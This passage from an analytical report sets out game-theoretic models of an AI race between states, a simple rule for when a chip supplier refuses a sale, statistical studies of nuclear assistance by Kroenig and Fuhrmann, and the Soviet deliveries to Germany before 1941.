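| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | C above 0.76 | C above 1.57 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | C above 2.16 | C above 3.63 |

With no gap, the states race if C is below 0.76, face the Trust problem if it is between 0.76 and 2.16, and both pause if it is above 2.16. With the gap, they race if C is below 0.70, face Subversion if it is between 0.70 and 1.57, and both pause if it is above 1.57.

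These thresholds are low. A government equal to its rival would join a pause even if it thought a catastrophe would be only about three-quarters as bad as victory would be good, and anyone who has human extinction in mind would surely put C far above that. But the thresholds depend heavily on σ, which nobody knows how to measure for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Halving σ to 0.1 raises the no-gap figures from 0.76 to 1.59 and from 2.16 to 8.86.

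Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so one of them always builds it. A mutual "pause" therefore ends with one state building superintelligence safely, which is closer to a slow and careful race than to a ban.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models a real ban, in which nobody builds anything and the world stays as it is. A state that cheats on the ban either wins or meets doom. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50 percent if k is 1, 10 percent if k is 9 and 1 percent if k is 99. At the 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, k would have to exceed about 5.7 to make cheating a bad bet.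 Cheating is more tempting under a real ban than in the model with a careful race, because the cheater has no competitor. In the careful-race model, a state that races alone from an equal start wins only 68 percent of the time.

The forum post's threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. A state that fears a rival's victory will race if it expects the rival to race, but that fear gives it no reason to break a ban that everyone else is keeping.

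### Helping a rival catch up

The following example goes beyond the paper by Roussel and colleagues, which doesn't discuss aid. If W = 1, σ = 0.2 and C = 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the game is Subversion. The leader pauses, the laggard races and wins 44 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6.6 percent. If the leader then sends enough chips and experts for the laggard to catch up, the game becomes Trust. The chance of catastrophe falls to zero if both states pause, but rises to 15 percent if both race. Aid to a rival can therefore make mutual restraint possible, but can't guarantee it.

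A selfish leader would hardly ever give aid. Its average payoff is 0.497 without aid. With aid, it gets 0.500 if both states pause and 0.275 if both race, so it would have to be about 98 percent sure of a mutual pause before helping. Aid would make the world as a whole safer if the chance of a mutual pause were above 56 percent. Between 56 and 98 percent, aid would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but the leader would still refuse because it doesn't want to give up its lead.

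Changing C does little to strengthen the case for aid. At C = 1.5, the leader still needs to be 88 percent sure. At C = 1.8, the laggard would have paused without any help, and helping it catch up only makes the pause less certain. At C = 0.5, both states race with or without aid, so the leader would gain nothing by giving up its advantage. The model supports the claim that great powers won't aid rivals, though mostly because of relative loss.

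A better way for the leader to persuade the laggard to pause is to promise it a share of the benefits. With the gap still at 0.2 and C = 1, reducing W from 1 to 0.75 is enough for both states to pause. The loser would then receive a quarter of what a safe winner receives, and the leader would keep its chips. But the laggard has to believe the promise, and the model assumes that the winner loses nothing by keeping it.

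Older work gives a stronger warning against narrowing the gap. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that later became a 2016 journal article, let each team choose any level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Enmity, which also runs from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, and at 1 a team minds it as much as a disaster. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

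safety = gap ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and aid reduces the gap from 0.6 to 0.2, the chance of disaster doubles from 40 to 80 percent. The leader cuts corners because the laggard is now close enough to win by doing the same.

Equipping a newcomer is usually dangerous too. If enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and no team knows how capable anyone is, the model gives a 50 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 67 percent with three. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In such a race only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

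*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2021) found that a moderately hostile laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Aid could therefore lead the laggard to use it. But the paper also found that between bitter enemies, a larger gap means more risk. A supplier therefore can't tell whether closing the gap would raise or lower the risk without knowing how hostile the recipient is, and hostility is hard to measure from outside.

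### Why the models disagree

In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, fear does much less to restrain a state. Writing for RAND, an American research organisation, they consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily important work. Two equal countries each choose normal or accelerated development. Whoever gets AGI first receives A, and the other country receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration is the best choice whatever the other country does if

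(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the left side is 12. If c is 10, both countries accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 15, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

In this model, a country never prefers restraint while its rival accelerates, however high c is. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it does when C is high enough. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who causes the harm. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on the winner's precautions, so a careful state makes the world safer whenever it wins. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates, so the other's restraint does nothing to reduce it. This second assumption suits dangers that come from the race itself, such as war,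 while the first better suits the risk of a runaway AI.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game, in which the countries earn something each year until AGI arrives, much as chip suppliers do. With the same numbers, c at 15, and a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving each year, mutual restraint breaks down if accelerating earns a country just 0.34 more per year, on a scale where winning is worth 100. A small yearly profit can outweigh a large danger in this game because AGI is probably years away.

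Repeated interaction can also lead two countries to hold back. If each values the income from continued cooperation, it may hold back because it expects the other to punish cheating by accelerating forever after. But countries can punish only the cheating they detect, so Abraham and colleagues call for ways to verify compliance.

Katzke and Futerman think the verification need not be close to perfect. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, with the same structure as the Trust outcome above. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, each state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that the other will. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, at C = 1 with no gap, a state would need 70 percent confidence. Katzke and Futerman's tolerance for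 bad verification follows from their choice to make mutual restraint worth ten times as much as a mutual race.

In another example, self-interest doesn't restrain a state. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that threatens humanity. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad for itself as the disaster. A selfish United States therefore builds. The same comparison could justify aid, since a government that couldn't win the race by itself might accept a 10 percent risk from an ally's project to avoid a 20 percent risk from a rival's.

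Models also disagree about how much a state gains by winning the race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a state that races while the other does not a payoff of 3, the same as if neither had raced. On that view, a state has little incentive to break a pause, because winning doesn't bring lasting dominance. Katzke and Futerman assume that winning does bring lasting dominance.

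Models also disagree about what happens when only the leader slows down. In the example with a gap of 0.2, a leader who pauses alone reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 6.6 percent. In a more detailed simulation of a leader and a follower, described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), slowing the leader raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 97 percent if its risk is capped, and to 87 percent if it has to do research with older models. The follower keeps racing and can catch up. If the follower depends on the leader's chips, the leader could avoid some of this by refusing to sell them.

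The models also disagree about secrecy, which affects how useful inspectors would be. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can raise the risk, because teams that learn they are close to their rivals cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that any lead guarantees a win. If luck also matters, teams gain less by cutting corners, and openness mostly helps by showing a team far behind that it has little hope of winning.

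In their main simulation, openness becomes the riskier condition above a decisiveness of about 6. Decisiveness works like 1/σ in the model of Roussel and colleagues, so σ = 0.2 corresponds to 5 and σ = 0.1 to 10. The values in Roussel and colleagues' charts therefore fall on both sides of the point above which inspections make the race more dangerous instead of safer.

History offers some support for both effects. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that in the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and hurried to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The visible launch of Sputnik, on the other hand, revealed a close rival and set off the space race. More recent theory favours openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms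 under a common risk of disaster and found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

### The supplier's own decision

Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, model a choice much closer to aid. A technologically advanced country decides whether to share a technology with both civilian and military uses, and a less advanced one decides whether to accept it. Both then divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. If peace holds, each consumes what it made. If conflict breaks out, they fight over the combined output, and each country's share equals its share of the weapons.

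Sharing technology increases total output, which can benefit the leader too, but it also helps the laggard arm. Camacho and colleagues found that the leader is more likely to block the transfer when the technological gap is large, when conflict is likely and when the laggard can absorb only part of the technology. A large gap matters because a very poor country has little output of its own to lose, so it puts most of what it gains into weapons.

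Suppose, as an extreme case, that conflict is certain, the two countries have equal resources apart from technology, and a technology transfer would make them fully equal. Under the model's payoff formula, the leader blocks the transfer if the laggard is less than one-eighth as productive as the leader, and otherwise shares. If the laggard starts at 5 percent of the leader's productivity, sharing reduces the leader's payoff from 0.64 to 0.50. If it starts at 20 percent, sharing raises the payoff from 0.42 to 0.50.

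Camacho and colleagues tested their predictions on patents that inventors took out abroad between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Transfers from leaders to laggards were less common, relative to other transfers, under the conditions the model predicts. This is modest evidence about AI, because patents are public documents, whereas chips are scarce goods. More importantly, the model leaves out the possibility of catastrophe. A leader that follows it might share with a fairly close rival, which is the kind of transfer that is most dangerous under Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

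None of these papers gives a rule for a supplier that fears a shared catastrophe, but a simple one is easy to construct. Let r be the chance that the recipient gets the same help elsewhere. Let d be the amount that the help adds to the chance of catastrophe, L the supplier's own loss in a catastrophe, and g its gain from the sale. Refusing makes a difference only with probability 1 − r, so a selfish supplier refuses if

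(1 − r) × d × L > g

Suppose a sale would earn $10 billion but raise the chance of a catastrophe costing the supplier's country $25 trillion by 0.1 percentage points. If no one else can supply the recipient, refusing avoids an expected loss of $25 billion, so the supplier refuses. If there is a 90 percent chance that the recipient gets the help elsewhere, refusing avoids an expected loss of only $2.5 billion, so the supplier sells. A firm that can lose at most $5 trillion sells even if it is the only source, because its expected loss is only $5 billion.

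A value of $25 trillion for L represents enormous economic damage, but it is far too low if the catastrophe kills everyone in the country. A government with 300 million citizens that valued each life at $10 million would put the loss at $3,000 trillion. It would refuse to sell unless the chance of another supplier stepping in was above 99.7 percent. The rule therefore predicts that leaders will refuse under almost any conditions if they count the deaths, but will often sell if they treat the catastrophe as a severe recession.

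With two capable suppliers, r becomes the chance that the other one sells, and the decision becomes a Trust problem. Suppose each supplier is a country that would lose $25 trillion. Refusing is better by $15 billion if the other also refuses, but if the other sells, refusing prevents nothing and gives up a share of the contract. Each would refuse as long as it thought the other's chance of selling was below 60 percent. An agreement among suppliers, like the one Belfield proposes, could keep both countries' estimates below that threshold.

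Such reassurance wouldn't be enough for the firm with at most $5 trillion to lose, since it prefers to sell even when every competitor refuses. Its government would have to make selling cost at least another $5 billion, through fines or lost business. If the firm thought there was a 90 percent chance a competitor would sell, the added cost would have to be $9.5 billion.

### What the models leave out

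Roussel and colleagues acknowledge many of their model's limits. States in the model choose only once, whereas real governments can change course as the technology develops. Real governments would probably pause for as long as extra safety work was worth more than getting ahead, and then start racing. The model also has only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause, which matters for aid because a supplier can bring another state into the race. Finally, the model doesn't let a state keep building while increasing its precautions, which many governments would claim to be doing.

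Another simplification is that the race ends with the first superintelligence, though a loser that kept going could still cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to include this possibility and found that it makes the race more dangerous, because a state's own care protects it less when the other state can also cause the harm. A supplier should therefore worry about a careless recipient even if that recipient has no hope of winning.

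Both states in the model of Roussel and colleagues also agree on C. In reality, a supplier that fears extinction may be selling to a government that regards the risk as science fiction. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that differing views would change the results. They also note that a country might do better by coming second and copying the winner, which would remove much of the reason to race. Speed might also cause small accidents, they add, and the political backlash could slow the fastest developer. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, lets the danger build up over a series of games and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation against the technology's spread.

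The value of C has to come from outside the model. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear of uncontrolled AI is rising, but that claim has to be checked against surveys and official statements, since their equations would work equally well if the fear were falling. Katzke and Futerman, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, likewise use payoffs to illustrate an argument. These payoffs show that restraint is stable if leaders value the outcomes in a certain way, but they are not evidence that any leader does.

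Nearly all these models treat a state as a single decision-maker, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out the "nested games" inside each country. In the supplier's rule, the export official, the governing party and the chipmaker would each have their own values for L and g.

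## Statistical studies of states that gave nuclear help

A model can be used to calculate when a supplier should refuse only if someone first decides how much the supplier stands to lose. Political scientists have studied the spread of nuclear weapons to see how governments weigh such losses in practice. Since the 1950s, several governments have had to decide whether to help another country towards a bomb, and some agreed. These cases provide the largest body of quantitative evidence on states aiding a dangerous technology, though the number of suppliers is small and nuclear weapons differ from AI in ways that limit the comparison.

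The most important studies concern sensitive nuclear assistance, or help directly related to making a bomb. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist then at Georgetown University, compared possible suppliers and recipients between 1951 and 2000 to find out why states give such help. In a companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (2009), he asked whether it made recipients more likely to get nuclear weapons.

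### Counting the suppliers

Kroenig counted a country as a recipient if a capable supplier had ever done one of three things for it:

- helped it design or build nuclear weapons;
- given it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, for which the usual benchmarks are 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium;
- helped it build a plant to enrich uranium or to reprocess used reactor fuel, which are the two ways to make that material.

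He left out reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges, missiles and bombers. At least two sources had to confirm each transfer. The recipient also had to be a country without nuclear weapons, which excludes American help for Britain's arsenal after Britain's first test.

His list contains twelve recipients and six suppliers:

| Supplier | Recipients and approximate start of help |
|---|---|
| France | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) |
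| China | Pakistan (1981), Iran (1984), Algeria (1986) |
| Pakistan | Iran (1987), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) |
| Soviet Union | China (1958) |
| Italy | Iraq (1976) |
| West Germany | Brazil (1979) |

That makes 14 pairs of supplier and recipient in half a century. The United States is not the supplier in any of them. China and the Soviet Union account for four of the pairs, so being a great power did not rule out helping. France, China and the Soviet Union, all permanent members of the UN Security Council, together account for nine, so having a permanent seat did not rule it out either.

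Kroenig's coding is coarse because it records only whether a country received sensitive help, not how much. He says Egypt failed to get a bomb partly because suppliers kept turning it away, yet he lists it as a recipient because France helped it with reprocessing. One modest plant therefore counts the same as France's help to Israel, which included a large reactor, a reprocessing plant, a weapon design and training.

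Secret help is the more obvious gap. Kroenig argues that such transfers generally come to light within a few years, so a list that ends in 2000 should miss little. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about undiscovered cases. A researcher compiling the same list in 2001 would have missed Pakistan's help to Libya, which became public only after Libya gave up its programme in late 2003.

The list also covers only state-sponsored transfers, as the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of Kroenig's later book explains. It leaves out smuggling by private firms unless a government was behind it. According to *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a collection of case studies, the foreign help a country obtained depended on its skill at procurement, suppliers' export controls, and some luck in finding a seller willing to bend the rules. A government could therefore have let a lot of help through without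 ever deciding to give it.

### Why some states helped and others refused

Kroenig (2010), in a Cato Institute article also called *Exporting the Bomb*, explains the pattern by what powerful states lose when another country gets the bomb. He calls a state powerful relative to a recipient if it could invade the recipient with ground troops. Such a state has a lot to lose if the recipient gets the bomb, because it can no longer invade safely and its threats to invade become less believable. It may also be drawn into crises around the new nuclear state, and it has to spend diplomatic and intelligence resources monitoring that state. Its allies also need its protection less once they have nuclear weapons of their own.

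A state too weak to invade the recipient has none of these advantages to lose. It may even gain, because the new bomb restricts a stronger rival. From this reasoning Kroenig drew three predictions:

- A state is less likely to help the more powerful it is relative to the recipient.
- It is more likely to help if the two share an enemy.
- It is less likely to help if it depends on a superpower for its security, because superpowers object to the spread of nuclear weapons anywhere and put pressure on their dependants.

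Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), which summarised the research shortly before the research was published, reports that the data supported all three. States that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to help. Economic motives seemed to matter little, although people often assume that countries sell nuclear technology because they are poor or eager for exports. Kroenig notes that suppliers often charged little or nothing. The Soviet Union "loaned" China the main components of an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland.

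This is good evidence that self-interest restrains some suppliers. The United States could send troops almost anywhere and had the most to lose from new nuclear states. It gave none of them sensitive help and tried to stop others from giving it, which self-interest can explain without assuming that American governments were unusually virtuous.

The same evidence counts against the broader claim that self-interest will keep great powers from aiding dangerous projects. Most of the suppliers on the list saw the danger but expected it to fall on others, and some helped for that reason. If the recipient's bomb mainly threatens the supplier's enemy, the expected loss in the supplier's rule set out earlier can be negative, in which case the supplier will help even without payment.

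All of the harms in Kroenig's explanation are relative losses. A recipient could also use its bomb against the state that helped build it, and Good Authority says this is why nuclear sharing looks puzzling. But that danger seemed remote enough for six governments to accept. The study therefore offers little direct evidence about helping a project whose failure would certainly kill the supplier's own people, because no recipient's bomb posed that kind of danger.

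Kroenig's theory implies that a strong state should worry even about a friend's bomb, since the friend will depend on it less. He later tested the theory against the simpler view that states fear an enemy's bomb and tolerate a friend's. If the theory is right, the president in the earlier invented case of an ally that wants 100,000 AI chips would have a reason to hesitate besides fear of an accident. That reason would be weak, though, if the chips kept the ally dependent on the next shipment.

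Some cases fit the theory badly. The Soviet Union bordered China and was much stronger, so by the first prediction it should have refused to help, but it helped anyway. Having the United States as a common enemy evidently mattered more. China turned Egypt down after Egypt began looking for a supplier in the 1960s, although China had no means of invading Egypt and so had little to lose by helping. These exceptions don't refute a statistical tendency, but with only 14 pairs, each one noticeably weakens the evidence for it.

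Why a state gave nuclear help is harder to establish than whether it did. Countries with a common enemy also tend to trade with each other, train each other's officials and trust each other's promises, and any of these could make help more likely. Data on states can also miss the profit of a single exporter or the ambitions of one ministry. A company may therefore have lobbied hard for a particular sale even though money didn't explain which states helped. Records of what ministers said to one another are better evidence of motives than regressions are.

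### How much difference the help made

The argument from self-interest also assumes that refusing to help makes a difference. If determined states would have built the bomb anyway, a supplier could help without doing much harm.

Kroenig tested this with yearly data on 156 countries. After he allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, political system and trade, countries that had received sensitive help were about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in any given year as countries that had not. Among the 18 countries with an active weapons programme, recipients were more than four times as likely to do so as non-recipients. This second comparison is fairer because it leaves out countries that never wanted a bomb.

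Suppliers do not choose recipients at random, so he also paired observations of countries that had received help with observations of similar countries that had not. In this smaller sample, the hazard was almost 13 times as high for countries that had received help. The help seems to have worked by giving recipients proven designs and experienced technicians, reducing their costs, and letting them advance before other governments could react. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was running.

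These multiples are imprecise. The standard error of the main estimate implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about twice to 28 times the hazard. Only nine countries got nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and the main model uses nine variables to explain when they did. Three of the nine, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. Kroenig reports that the result remains statistically significant if he drops any one of these three, but not if he drops any two.

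Six countries got the bomb without sensitive help. Domestic industry mattered even more than foreign suppliers. Countries that made their own steel and had a large electricity supply were about 30 times as likely to get the bomb in any given year as similar countries that did not. Refusing help probably made the most difference to countries that had a weapons programme but lacked the industry to complete it.

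### Help meant for civilian use

Most nuclear trade is officially civilian. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, covering areas such as reactors, fuel, research and training. He found that suppliers used these agreements mainly to strengthen allies and to win over the enemies of their enemies. He found very little support for the idea that concern about the spread of weapons decided who got help.

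In his doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, he had looked at agreements that his theory failed to predict. They suggested that oil producers might be more likely to get nuclear help, which would point to a commercial motive, and that new suppliers might behave differently from established ones. He tested both ideas statistically and found no significant support for either. As with sensitive help, strategic motives seemed to explain more than commercial ones.

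Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that had received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, particularly if they faced threats to their security. The association held even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann argued that the help gives a country material and expertise it can later use for weapons, which makes a weapons programme cheaper and more tempting. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

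If Fuhrmann is right, suppliers can add to a danger without intending to, and a government can't protect itself just by refusing to sell bomb parts. For example, the plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Kroenig's definition of sensitive help leaves reactors out, so India counts in his data as a country that got the bomb without such help.

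The main difficulty is telling whether civilian nuclear help or interest in a bomb came first. A government already considering a bomb has good reason to ask for a civilian reactor, which would then seem to have caused the weapons programme. Civilian and sensitive help also overlap. West Germany helped Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing as part of a civilian power programme, so some of the apparent effect of civilian help could come from the sensitive help that went with it.

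Kroenig's own data give a reason for doubt. Countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were less likely to get nuclear weapons, and in some versions of his model this was statistically significant. He suggests that countries may have accepted civilian technology in exchange for giving up the bomb, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty intended. But the two studies measure different things. Fuhrmann looked at agreements, and at the start of weapons programmes as well as finished weapons, while Kroenig tested whether countries that had ever received reactor help were more or less likely to get weapons. Reactor help could lead many governments to explore building a bomb even if few of them ended up with one.

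Kroenig was also one of the four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), published in the same journal as the original article. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow continued the debate in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), using data on technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology. They found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This supports Fuhrmann's concern and links the agency's help to an outcome its inspectors are supposed to prevent.

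A later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), reaches a more reassuring conclusion about civilian nuclear power. It accepts that an energy programme gives a country more of the means to build a bomb, but argues that the programme also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. On this account, monitoring and penalties offset much of the technology's danger. A supplier that takes the low rate of proliferation as proof that its exports are harmless, and so stops monitoring, could be making a serious mistake.

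### Agreements among suppliers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Its nuclear-armed members promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, and the other members promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Ten of the twelve recipients on Kroenig's list first got sensitive help after 1970, five of them in the 1970s, which suggests that the treaty did not quickly stop such help.

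Much of the explanation is that the main suppliers had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France and China stayed out until 1992, and Pakistan has never joined. Italy and West Germany were members by the time they helped Iraq and Brazil, but the treaty lets members sell enrichment and reprocessing technology, the trade Kroenig considers most dangerous, if it is for peaceful use and under inspection.

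India's test persuaded the suppliers to add rules of their own. Seven governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975. In 1978 the members of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group published common guidelines, which require inspections of listed exports and call for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. France's participation was especially useful because it was a leading exporter not yet bound by the treaty.

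The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no penalties of its own. Members apply its guidelines through their national export licences and decide by consensus, and powerful members have pressed for exceptions. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from its usual requirement that buyers accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India could then buy civilian nuclear technology while keeping its weapons.

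Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain the Nonproliferation Treaty as collusion between the superpowers. Both the United States and the Soviet Union stood to lose influence as more countries acquired the bomb. Yet each might have tolerated a friendly country getting the bomb, because that would mostly trouble the other superpower. Both did better by agreeing to oppose all new nuclear states, with each restraining the countries that depended on it.

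The word "collusion" fits because the arrangement resembles a cartel, in which companies agree not to undercut one another. On this account, the superpowers wanted rules out of self-interest, and the rules let each act on that interest without fearing that the other would arm its friends. This differs from the claim that each would have refused to give nuclear help even without an agreement. The account also explains how bitter rivals could cooperate while trusting each other only as far as they could check.

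### Changed interests or added rules

In Kroenig's data, the number of countries receiving sensitive nuclear help for the first time fell from five in the 1970s to three in the 1980s and two in the 1990s. These numbers are very small, and part of the fall may be due to lower demand, since fewer governments were seeking a bomb.

Treaty members were less likely to supply nuclear help. The treaty could have changed their behaviour, or it could have attracted states that were already cautious, since a government that doesn't intend to export a reprocessing plant gives up little by promising not to.

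Either China's interests or its treaty obligations could explain the decline in its sensitive nuclear exports, because both changed during roughly the same years. Kroenig, quoted in Good Authority, suggests that as China prepared to use its forces further from home, it had more reason to fear interference from distant nuclear states. This may have contributed to the decline. But China also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and came under American pressure over its sales.

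France is a better test of Kroenig's account of military power. It was the most frequent supplier on the list, and its ability to invade Pakistan or Taiwan did not grow much between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the account does not easily explain why France stopped supplying nuclear help. Pressure from the United States explains more. In the 1970s, the United States got France to abandon the sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea and worked with Canada on stricter conditions for everyone. American laws of 1976 and 1977 added a financial threat by cutting off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside agreed limits.

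The effect of such threats is hard to measure. According to the ISSF roundtable on a book about American non-proliferation sanctions, leaders anticipate sanctions when they decide whether to pursue a bomb. The most successful threats never have to be carried out, so they leave no sanctions to count. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will mostly see stubborn governments and conclude that sanctions fail.

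Even the United States, with the strongest interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, did not always act on it. Cleary found in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that American policymakers often failed to put non-proliferation above their other goals when circumstances called for it, and were unwilling to risk a valuable relationship over a partner's fuel plant. Kroenig's data cannot capture this kind of failure, because a government that ignores another supplier's sale has not supplied anything itself.

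## Historical cases of states supplying dangerous partners

Diplomatic papers and memoirs sometimes show what ministers knew when they approved a shipment and what they hoped to get for it, which export statistics can't. They are especially informative about Soviet supplies to Germany before 1941 and to China in the 1950s. The evidence on China's help to Pakistan and Russia's current dealings with North Korea is patchier, but these cases are more recent and involve nuclear-armed suppliers.

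### Soviet help for Germany

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force or tanks after the First World War. The Soviet government helped the German army evade these limits by letting it train on Soviet territory. German fighter pilots trained secretly at Lipetsk from about 1926 and tank commanders at Kama, near Kazan, from 1929, while German specialists tested chemical weapons at a third site. In return, Soviet officers could study German methods, including in Germany. Both governments were diplomatic outcasts and hostile to Poland, so the arrangement resembles the pattern Kroenig later found in nuclear aid, in which states tend to help those who share their enemies.

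The schools closed in 1933, after Hitler came to power. Germany soon began training its pilots and tank crews at home and no longer needed Soviet help. Lipetsk had trained only about 120 fighter pilots, a tiny part of the air force that attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, but it had preserved skills that the treaty was meant to make Germany lose.

Trade between the two countries then collapsed. German imports from the Soviet Union fell from 223 million Reichsmarks in 1934 to about 50 million in 1938. They recovered because Germany was preparing for a war in which Britain would blockade it. If Germany lost its Asian suppliers, for instance, it had only enough rubber for two months. On 19 August 1939, four days before the two signed their non-aggression pact, Germany gave the Soviet Union a credit of 200 million Reichsmarks to buy German machinery. In February 1940 the Soviet Union promised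 raw materials worth 420 to 430 million Reichsmarks over roughly the next year, about eight times what Germany had bought in 1938.

In January 1940 Steinhardt, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that the Soviets would supply Germany with 500,000 tons of apatite, a mineral used to make fertiliser, that year. A German embassy official had told him this in confidence. The two sides were still discussing a similar quantity of manganese, which Germany needed for hard steel. By June 1941 the Soviets had sent Germany roughly 1.5 million tons of grain and nearly 900,000 tons of oil, and their railways had also carried rubber there from East Asia.

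In return, Germany let Stalin take eastern Poland and the Baltic states under secret terms in the pact, and sent him machine tools, sample aircraft and an unfinished heavy cruiser. Stalin also expected Germany and the Western powers to exhaust each other, which seemed reasonable until France fell in six weeks in 1940.

Stalin bargained hard at first. In September 1940, Karl Schnurre, a German trade negotiator, warned his superiors that the Soviets might suspend deliveries because Germany's were late, according to a summary of captured German papers in ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*. But in the spring of 1941, when the danger was greatest, Stalin sent more. Soviet deliveries lagged after a new trade agreement in January, then soared in March and stayed high, according to a German memorandum that ibiblio also lists. Hitler had already ordered his generals to prepare the invasion of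 the Soviet Union. On 15 May, five weeks before it began, Schnurre thought Germany could ask for even larger deliveries.

Stalin had plenty of warnings. Churchill sent one that April. In May, Germany intercepted a Soviet dispatch, also in the papers ibiblio lists, warning that Germany might force a war, so some Soviet officials evidently saw the danger. Soviet agents in Berlin reported preparations for an attack until a few days before it came, and Stalin dismissed one of these agents as a source of disinformation.

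In a doctoral thesis on Soviet-German trade, Ericson (1995) explains that Stalin, like most of the world, assumed Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking. Germany invaded without one on 22 June 1941, and Stalin then assumed that the Red Army would repel the attack. Trains were still carrying Soviet goods to Germany in the last hours before the invasion, and the aid stopped only because Germany attacked. Ericson concludes that Soviet supplies enabled the German army to reach the outskirts of Moscow, and that a little more might have been fatal to the Soviet Union. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war.

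It is less clear what a refusal would have achieved. Germany might have attacked earlier, when the Red Army was even less prepared, so the deliveries may have given Stalin some of the time he wanted. But by March 1941 he was sending fuel to an army gathering on his border.

### Why enemies trade

The Soviet Union was formally at peace with Germany when it sent these supplies, but governments have also traded with countries they were fighting. Mariya Grinberg, a political scientist at MIT, argues in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (2021) that a government at war wants the revenue from trade but does not want its enemy to gain military strength. It therefore keeps trading products that the enemy will take a long time to turn into military power and products that its own economy can't do without.

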